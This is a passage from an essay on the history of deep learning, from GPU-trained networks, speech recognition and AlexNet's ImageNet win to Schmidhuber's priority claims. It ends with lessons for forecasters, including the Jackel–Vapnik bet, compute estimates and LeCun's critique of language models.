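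The most direct challenge to pre-training came from Switzerland, and it used neither remedy. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether deep networks really failed with plain backpropagation or just needed more training time. They ran the training on a graphics processor, a chip with many small units that work in parallel, designed to draw video games. Until 2007, programmers had to disguise other calculations as graphics operations. Then the manufacturer Nvidia released CUDA, which let them write ordinary programs for its chips. It made training about 40 times faster, and the group distorted all 60,000 images afresh before every pass. They got the following results on MNIST:

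| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.49% | 23 hours |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.46% | 44 hours |
| 4 | 6.7 | 0.41% | 67 hours |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.35% | 115 hours |
| 9 | 8.9 | 0.44% | 108 hours |

The best network had no convolutions or pre-training, yet it beat the record of 0.39 per cent set by a pre-trained convolutional network. Cireşan and colleagues called the improvement significant, although it amounts to four digits in 10,000 and could easily be chance. More importantly, they found that plain backpropagation could train five or even nine hidden layers. Training the best network on an ordinary processor would have taken about six months, which helps explain why nobody had tried. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

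LeCun told Mitchell in 2026 that he, Hinton and Bengio had all been "obsessed" with unsupervised learning, and that pre-training turned out not to be useful, because rectified units, proper normalisation and a few other tricks were enough. The evidence supports him for large labelled data sets. It is weaker for small ones, because the Swiss group's distortions supplied an almost endless stream of labelled examples, and even that group thought pre-training promising where examples were few. Pre-training was still useful historically, because it persuaded people to train deep networks when they expected this to fail. Speech was one of the first areas where it succeeded.

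### Speech came first

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short slices, typically 100 a second. Its acoustic model estimates which sound each slice belongs to, and other parts of the system assemble the sounds into words. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton used a pre-trained deep network as the acoustic model. On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences, the network got 23.0 per cent of the sounds wrong, compared with 24.4 per cent for the best earlier method they listed. Hinton told Mitchell that the result was "a bit better than the best technology", and that this was enough for the speech groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google to switch.

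The gains grew on larger tasks. In 2012 a joint paper by researchers from Toronto and the three companies reported results on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. Trained on 309 hours of speech, the older type of acoustic model got 27.4 per cent of words wrong, and a deep network got 18.5 per cent wrong. The older type needed about 2,000 hours to match the deep network. For Google's voice input, the error fell from 16.0 to 12.3 per cent, although the older system had been trained on much more speech. Google put neural networks into Android's speech recognition that year.

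Hinton says speech came first because it had large labelled data sets, which the US defence research agency DARPA had paid for in order to compare systems. Each slice of audio counts as an example, so one hour of transcribed speech supplies 360,000. Vision had nothing similar until ImageNet. Speech researchers also had the hardware. At NIPS in 2009, Hinton told an audience of roughly a thousand that Nvidia's graphics processors would make their programs about thirty times faster. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company declined.

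### ImageNet and the methods AlexNet beat

Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007 to collect photographs of every kind of object people commonly encounter, not to help neural networks. She took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years, even with three people checking each of the 14 million images. The collection attracted little notice in 2009, so Li turned part of it into a yearly competition.

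Entrants in the ImageNet competition trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers tested them on 150,000 more. The usual score is the top-five error, the share of test images for which the right category is not among a program's five best guesses. Programs that used SVMs won in 2010 and 2011.

The strongest methods of those years worked in stages. A program first described many small patches of the photograph with SIFT, a hand-designed summary of the directions of the edges in a patch. It then combined the descriptions into one long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, which recorded how the patches differed from typical ones. Finally, a classifier such as an SVM learned a single layer of weights for those numbers. These systems took years of careful work, but the labels had no influence on the features. Bengio and LeCun had criticized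 kernels for the same reason.

### How AlexNet worked

Alex Krizhevsky, a doctoral student of Hinton's in Toronto, built the network, but it was Ilya Sutskever who insisted on the project and prepared the images. Hinton, who "didn't really want to work on it", bought two graphics processors for Krizhevsky's bedroom. Hinton told Mitchell that LeCun had seen that a convolutional network could win, but that all the students and postdocs LeCun tried to interest had declined.

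AlexNet takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first five layers are convolutional, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. The filters in the first layer cover 11 by 11 pixels, and those in the last three are 3 by 3. After some of these layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest output in each small neighbourhood. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units follow, and then a fully connected output layer of 1,000 units, one per category. The network has 60 million weights. Only about 2.3 million of them are in the convolutional layers, but removing one of the middle layers raised the error rate of the network's top prediction by about two percentage points, so depth mattered as well as size.

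The network was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor. Krizhevsky split the filters evenly between two processors, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took about 90 passes through the images and five to six days.

With 60 million weights, even 1.2 million images were too few to prevent overfitting, which is fitting the accidents of the training data. Krizhevsky and colleagues had two main defences:

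- **Image crops.** They shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random patches of 224 by 224 and their mirror images, which gave up to 2,048 versions of each photograph. For a test image, the program averaged its predictions over ten patches.
- **Dropout.** For each training example, the program switched off every unit in the first two fully connected layers with probability one half. A unit could then not rely on particular other units being present, and had to learn features that were useful in many combinations. In testing, all the units were on but their outputs were halved. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

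The 2012 results were:

| Entry | Top-five error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up: several classifiers on Fisher vectors | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Average of five such networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven, two of them first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

The 15.3 per cent error rate came from seven networks, two of which had learned from 15 million labelled images instead of 1.2 million. However, a single network trained only on the competition's images still beat the runner-up by eight points. Most of that lead must have come from learning all the features in a large, deep network, which the data, the graphics processors and the defences against overfitting had made possible. The individual refinements had much smaller effects. On the 2010 test images, averaging over ten patches reduced the error by 1.3 points, a normalisation step by 1.2 and overlapping the pooling neighbourhoods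 by 0.3. Krizhevsky and colleagues used no unsupervised pre-training, "even though we expect that it will help".

### How quickly vision researchers switched

Krizhevsky presented the result in October 2012 to a packed room at a vision conference in Florence. The vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues remembered leading figures objecting that the method would not work for other tasks, such as finding objects in pictures. He also recalled that Li asked LeCun whether these models differed fundamentally from the ones LeCun had invented in the 1980s, and that LeCun said they were exactly the same. The researcher remembered the numbers only roughly. He gave error rates of about 27 per cent for the other entries and 17 per cent for AlexNet, which he said had 100 million weights, but he got the gap in error rates nearly right.

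Some of the most vigorous opponents changed their minds at once. Hinton names Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, who looked at the results and accepted that he had been right, something he says "never happens in science". Zisserman's group took up neural networks and, by Hinton's account, was building better ones than Toronto's after about a year. LeCun told Mitchell that nobody could get a paper using neural networks into CVPR in 2012, and that by 2014 nobody could get one in without them. His claim about 2012 is an exaggeration. CVPR rejected his own paper that year but accepted one on convolutional networks from Cireşan's group.

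### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

That group worked with Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, and he has long objected to histories that run from Hinton's deep belief net to AlexNet. He sets out his alternative in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022). Its account of convolutional networks on graphics processors is well supported. In SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021), he says that his group's network, DanNet, won four image recognition contests before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. The four included 2011 contests in reading Chinese handwriting and recognising traffic signs, and a 2012 contest in finding dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue. According to Schmidhuber's page on the 2012 contest, *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, the winning network used no unsupervised pre-training.

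The AlexNet paper describes its design as "somewhat similar" to the convolutional network in the Lugano group's earlier 2011 paper, and cites the group's 2012 work for the best MNIST result. These citations don't show that the Toronto group simply adopted the Swiss network, which is what Schmidhuber suggested in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013). His group also wasn't the first to run neural networks on graphics processors. Cireşan and colleagues themselves cite Microsoft researchers who did so in 2005, and a 2009 convolutional network that trained about 100 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary one.

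Schmidhuber also claims priority for pre-training. In *The Deep Learning Artificial Neural Networks (NNs)*, he writes that he trained a stack of recurrent networks without labels in the early 1990s, and that Hinton's justification in 2006 was essentially his own. But having the idea early doesn't mean his work caused the revival, and he acknowledges in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) that Hinton and Salakhutdinov's paper "helped to arouse interest" in deep networks. The timeline also includes a better candidate for neglected evidence, which is that his group's long short-term memory won three handwriting competitions with secret test sets in 2009, three years before AlexNet's results were presented in Florence.

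His most debatable claim is that rectified units and dropout helped AlexNet but were not really required to win vision contests, and that all that mattered was speeding up known methods with graphics processors. His group's victories support this for the contests it entered. But the traffic sign contest had 43 categories, while ImageNet had 1,000 and used photographs where the object could be almost anywhere. On ImageNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that their network overfitted substantially without dropout, and they wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

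## What forecasters could have known, and what they can learn

### The 1995 bet

In 1995 Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik made two bets about neural networks. Jackel headed the group at Bell Labs where Vapnik, LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Cortes all worked in the 1990s. He bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with mathematical conditions and bounds, of why large neural networks worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they would not, though he would still win if he found the explanation himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using large networks of that kind, trained by backpropagation.

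Hinton later showed the document in an online lecture and said that both men had been wrong. Each lost the bet he had proposed. The theory Jackel had bet on had not arrived by 2000, and in his 2026 lecture Mitchell said that researchers still lack a fundamental explanation of why learning from examples works. Vapnik had bet that "nobody" would be using neural networks in 2005, but Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were all working on them that year. He would have lost even if the bet covered only networks like those of 1995, because Simard and his Microsoft colleagues had set a record on MNIST in 2003 with a simple convolutional network trained by backpropagation.

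Vapnik's bet was a much better forecast of what researchers would do than this result suggests. If he had said "few machine learning researchers", he would have won easily in 2005, but he would have lost easily in 2015.

Both men gave theory a large role in their bet, which made sense when data were scarce. A researcher with only a few hundred examples can't measure a method's accuracy reliably and needs some other reason to trust it. A researcher with a million examples can rely on a large test set instead. The essay *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* argues that big data therefore widened the choice of methods, because researchers can validate many more methods on data than they can justify from first principles. Vapnik disagreed, and continued to criticise deep learning as ad hoc after it succeeded.

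### Computing power, data and methods

Hinton attributes the long wait to computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small, and initial weights that researchers made too small. Jeff Dean of Google also blamed too little computing power and a lack of large data sets, according to High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*.

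A rough calculation tests the claim about computers. For each training example, a network does one multiplication and one addition per connection on the way forward, and about twice as much work on the way back. That makes six operations per connection:

| Network | Examples processed in training | Connections | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit network, 1989 | 168,000 | 64,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
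| LeNet-5, 1998 | 1.2 million | 340,000 | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 108 million | 720 million | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |

AlexNet took about 190,000 times as much calculation as LeNet-5. LeCun's 1989 network trained for three days on a Sun workstation, and at that speed AlexNet would have taken about 60,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster would still have needed 60 years, so Hinton's "thousands" for computing speed is too low for a network of this size. The ImageNet competition supplied 165 times as many images as the 7,291 digits LeCun had in 1989, so Hinton's figure for data is about right by that comparison. It supplied only 20 times as many images as MNIST, though photographs contain far more detail than digits.

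Nobody could have trained AlexNet in 1995, then. It doesn't follow that computers and data were all that researchers lacked. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher, rebuilt the 1989 network to see how much he could improve it with later knowledge. The original digits were apparently lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and used the same numbers as LeCun, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop. The rebuilt network got 4.1 per cent of the test digits wrong, compared with 5.0 per cent in 1989, and Karpathy then began to change things:

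| Version | Training digits | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Newer error measure and way of adjusting weights | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| The same, plus randomly shifted digits | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| The same, plus dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| Newer methods | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Newer methods removed about 60 per cent of the errors, while seven times as much data removed a third. On this small problem, methods mattered more than Hinton suggested in his summary. Some of these methods were also within reach early on. Shifting the digits gave the largest single improvement, and LeCun told Mitchell that Patrice Simard had a closely related idea at Bell Labs, to train a network to give the same answer when a digit moved or turned slightly.

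However, better methods also depend on computing power. Karpathy's best version with the original amount of data trained for almost four times as long, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. Finding good methods takes many more runs than using them. At three days a run, a researcher with one workstation could try about 120 variations in a year, and Karpathy's laptop could run as many in three hours. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, sums this up as "the idea follows the compute". One of his examples is the residual network of 2015, in which extra connections skip layers so that very deep networks can learn. Its inventors found the design after months of trial and error.

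Software held researchers back too. Before LeCun could test convolutional networks in the late 1980s, he and Léon Bottou had to write their own simulator, including an interpreter for the programming language Lisp. Hinton, who was supervising LeCun in Toronto by then, thought LeCun was getting nothing done. LeCun writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that available hardware and software tools have greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

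### Was 2012 a jump?

The winner of the first ImageNet competition, in 2010, had a top-five error of 28.2 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The winning error was 25.8 per cent in 2011 and 15.3 per cent in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the 2012 drop at only three to six years of progress at the earlier rate.

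The lower figure comes from extrapolating in a straight line. The error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, so another year at that rate would have brought it to 23.4 per cent. AlexNet's error without extra training data was 16.4 per cent, which is seven points lower, or about three years of progress at that rate. But a straight line is a poor model of error rates, because going from 50 to 49 per cent is much easier than going from 2 to 1 per cent. AI Impacts repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which gave four years, and with its reciprocal, which gave six. All three results are below the ten years AI Impacts used as its threshold for a large discontinuity.

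AI Impacts itself warns that two years of results are almost no evidence of the shape of the trend. The calculation may also understate the break. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the winner a year earlier, so the older methods had probably stopped improving. Compared with a flat trend, AlexNet was further ahead than any of the three figures implies.

The break in the ImageNet results was partly due to which methods were entered. Mitchell says that AlexNet was the only neural network in the 2012 competition. A method that has improved steadily elsewhere will look like a sudden leap when it first enters a contest. Forecasters who followed neural networks had several warnings that they could not have got from the ImageNet results alone.

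### The warnings and who saw them

| Date | Result | Who could easily have known | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | A convolutional network sets the record on MNIST | Handwriting researchers | Small, simple images |
| 2009 | Long short-term memory wins three handwriting contests | Entrants and organisers | One kind of task |
| 2009–2010 | Deep networks improve speech recognition | Speech groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google | Small gains at first |
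| 2010 | Plain backpropagation trains nine hidden layers on a graphics processor | Readers of neural network papers | Digits again |
| 2011 | A convolutional network wins a traffic sign contest | Vision researchers | Only 43 categories |

People who noticed the early results often had sensible reasons to discount them. In a 2021 conversation reprinted in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024), Peter Norvig's interviewer recalled Daphne Koller saying, in about 2003, that the best handwriting systems were neural networks but were too ad hoc to be worth concentrating on. Norvig, a former research director at Google, had reacted in much the same way. He remembered researchers discussing what to change for the sake of a single digit, "sample number 347", and had thought they were tuning their networks to the test. In hindsight he felt he should still have recognised from the results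 that the approach was good.

Statisticians pointed out in 1994 that handwritten digits were a special case, because they are a small set of simple shapes and the training data was unusually complete. Success on digits was weak evidence of how well neural networks would handle photographs, and vision researchers told Hinton so.

By the end of 2011 this objection was much weaker. The same basic method had done well on handwriting, speech and traffic signs, and it was more likely that the method was good in general than that each result had its own special explanation. Hinton told Mitchell that the large companies drew this conclusion only after 2012, when they had seen neural networks succeed at both speech and vision. A forecaster could reasonably have reached it a year earlier, as LeCun did in his 2011 talk at MIT.

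Still, the people with the best information disagreed. LeCun's students did not want to work on ImageNet, and neither did Hinton at first, so it would be unreasonable to expect an outsider in 2011 to have been confident.

### Three lessons for forecasters

One proposed lesson is to watch results and ignore prestige. Mitchell advises researchers to question authority and not to be slow to respond when a new approach appears. He thinks what works best wins in the long run, but personalities and persuasion strongly influence who works on what in the short run. He also finds that senior researchers are the slowest to change, perhaps because they have the most to lose.

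For most of the period, neural networks did not outperform other methods, apart from a slight lead on digit recognition. A forecaster who followed the evidence would have backed SVMs for most problems in 2000 and switched to neural networks in about 2010, two years before most vision researchers. But that forecaster would not have identified neural networks while they were out of favour.

A second lesson is to watch computing power and data. The best-known version of this lesson is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, which Liu quotes. Sutton argues that building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first, but the approach later stops improving and is overtaken by one that relies on more computation, through search and learning. The hand-designed features that AlexNet beat fit this pattern well, but SVMs fit it less well because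 they were also a general learning method.

Forecasters could have recognised the importance of computing power at the time. In a 1989 article quoted in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, Naomi Freundlich credited cheap memory and greater computer power for much of the revival of neural networks in that decade. But everybody knew that computers were getting faster, and people still made opposite decisions. In the 1950s Marvin Minsky concluded that a network which could imagine things was either a bad idea or would need thousands or millions of neurons. He couldn't afford that many, so he gave up. In the early 1980s Norvig and his fellow students built a network and ran it on a real problem overnight, then for another day, but it did not converge. They could not tell whether it needed another day or a computer a million times faster, and they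 went back to writing rules.

Hinton told Mitchell that after 1986 his group thought they had solved everything, and "little did we know we had". They did not realise that their main problem was a lack of data and computing power.

A more useful lesson is to compare how each method's computing needs grow with the amount of data. SVMs were at a disadvantage here because their kernel tables grow with the square of the number of examples. Forecasters could have worked this out in the 1990s, and it suggested that neural networks would gain ground as data sets grew. But they could not have inferred from it when this would happen, or whether larger networks would learn any better. Extrapolating size also doesn't predict new designs. Karpathy guessed that the neural networks of 2055 would be basically those of 2022, only much bigger. Someone making the same guess in 1989 could have anticipated networks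 like AlexNet, but not the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The third and most tempting lesson is to expect a minority approach to win. Mitchell describes the history of machine learning as successive waves of perceptrons, symbolic methods, neural networks, probabilistic methods, and then neural networks again. Each new wave began with few followers.

The objection is survivorship bias. People tell the story of neural networks because they came back, and rarely discuss the approaches that did not. If a field has 50 neglected approaches and one of them eventually takes over, a forecaster could correctly predict that a neglected approach will win and still have only a 2 per cent chance of picking it at random. Neglect by itself is very weak evidence in an approach's favour. By 2003, neural networks had more evidence than that, including a commercial cheque reader and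 a record on a standard benchmark.

### What the persisters got wrong

Even the researchers who were right about neural networks were wrong about much else. In the early 1980s Hinton preferred Boltzmann machines, which have a neat probabilistic interpretation. Liu quotes his arguments against trying backpropagation. One was that the method could not make identical units become different, a problem solved by starting with small random weights. Another was that training would get stuck in local minima and so "wasn't really worth investigating". Supporters of SVMs later used the local minima argument against him.

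When Hinton did try backpropagation, he nearly dismissed it again. He gave a network eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and trained it to switch on the output that matched the active input. In a Boltzmann machine, the three hidden units would have to represent the eight cases with the eight possible patterns of on and off. Hinton looked for these patterns in the new network, did not find them and decided that the method was not much good. Then he saw that the error was zero, because the network had found a solution that used values between on and off.

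Hinton told Mitchell that, shortly before the books that popularised backpropagation were published, he withdrew as an author because he thought Boltzmann machines were the future and backpropagation was "a silly idea". He now calls this a mistake. Later he, LeCun and Bengio all overestimated unsupervised pre-training. Hinton also says that in 2012 his group did not really expect neural networks to master language, even though their first impressive example, in 1986, was a tiny language model.

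The researchers who kept working on neural networks were right that a network should learn its own features from data, but for a long time they were wrong about how to train it and what limited its performance. These errors make it harder to treat their later success as evidence of foresight. A forecaster who deferred to Hinton in 1984, for example, would have backed the wrong kind of neural network.

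### The comparison with language models

LeCun now uses the episode as a warning about large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. He told Mitchell in 2026 that research communities get into "very deep local minima" and dismiss contrary evidence until it is overwhelming. He said language models are "sucking the air out of the room". LeCun has a stake in the matter, because he left Meta for a start-up with a different approach, according to a *Financial Times* interview quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*.

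LeCun also makes a technical argument. A language model can predict the next word because the number of possible words is limited. No program can predict how every leaf and every ripple on a pond will move in a video of a country road. LeCun wants to train networks to form a more abstract description of what they observe, without such details, and to predict how that description will change. A system could then consider several series of actions, predict the result of each and choose the one that comes closest to its goal. He points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies have millions of hours of recorded driving and still can't build a car that learns as quickly.

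Some historical examples also count against LeCun's view. Hinton reminded Mitchell that in about 2015, when neural networks were already translating language, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that they might recognise objects but would never handle language. Liu collects similar verdicts, including Noam Chomsky's 2022 statement that language models had "achieved zero" in explaining language. Even if the SVM years show that a majority can be wrong, critics of neural networks have often been wrong too, as these examples show. Liu doubts that such arguments settle anything, because anyone can draw the opposite lesson from the same history.

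Sutton's lesson favours learning from large amounts of computation over building in human knowledge, but both language models and LeCun's alternative do this, so the lesson does not decide the dispute either. LeCun's alternative is also a deep neural network trained by backpropagation. The disagreement is about what the network should predict, so a victory for LeCun would be a smaller change than the one in 2012.

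The comparison with SVMs is weakest on recent results. The older vision methods had stalled by 2012, but systems built on language models show no such plateau in late 2026. They complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Anyone who expected them to stop at fluent text has been wrong, but LeCun's claim is narrower. Programs and proofs are sequences of symbols, like text, so success with them is little evidence of how quickly a machine can learn to drive or clear a table.

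He already has some evidence on images. He told Mitchell that networks trained without labels to predict abstract descriptions now provide better features for classifying images than networks trained with labels. Results like this are more useful to a forecaster than the analogy with SVMs, especially if they spread to robots and driving as neural networks once spread from digits to speech. They may also be harder to obtain than AlexNet's. Krizhevsky needed two graphics processors in his bedroom, but if a rival to language models needs anything like their computing power, a small group of believers will not be able to prove its case with so little hardware.
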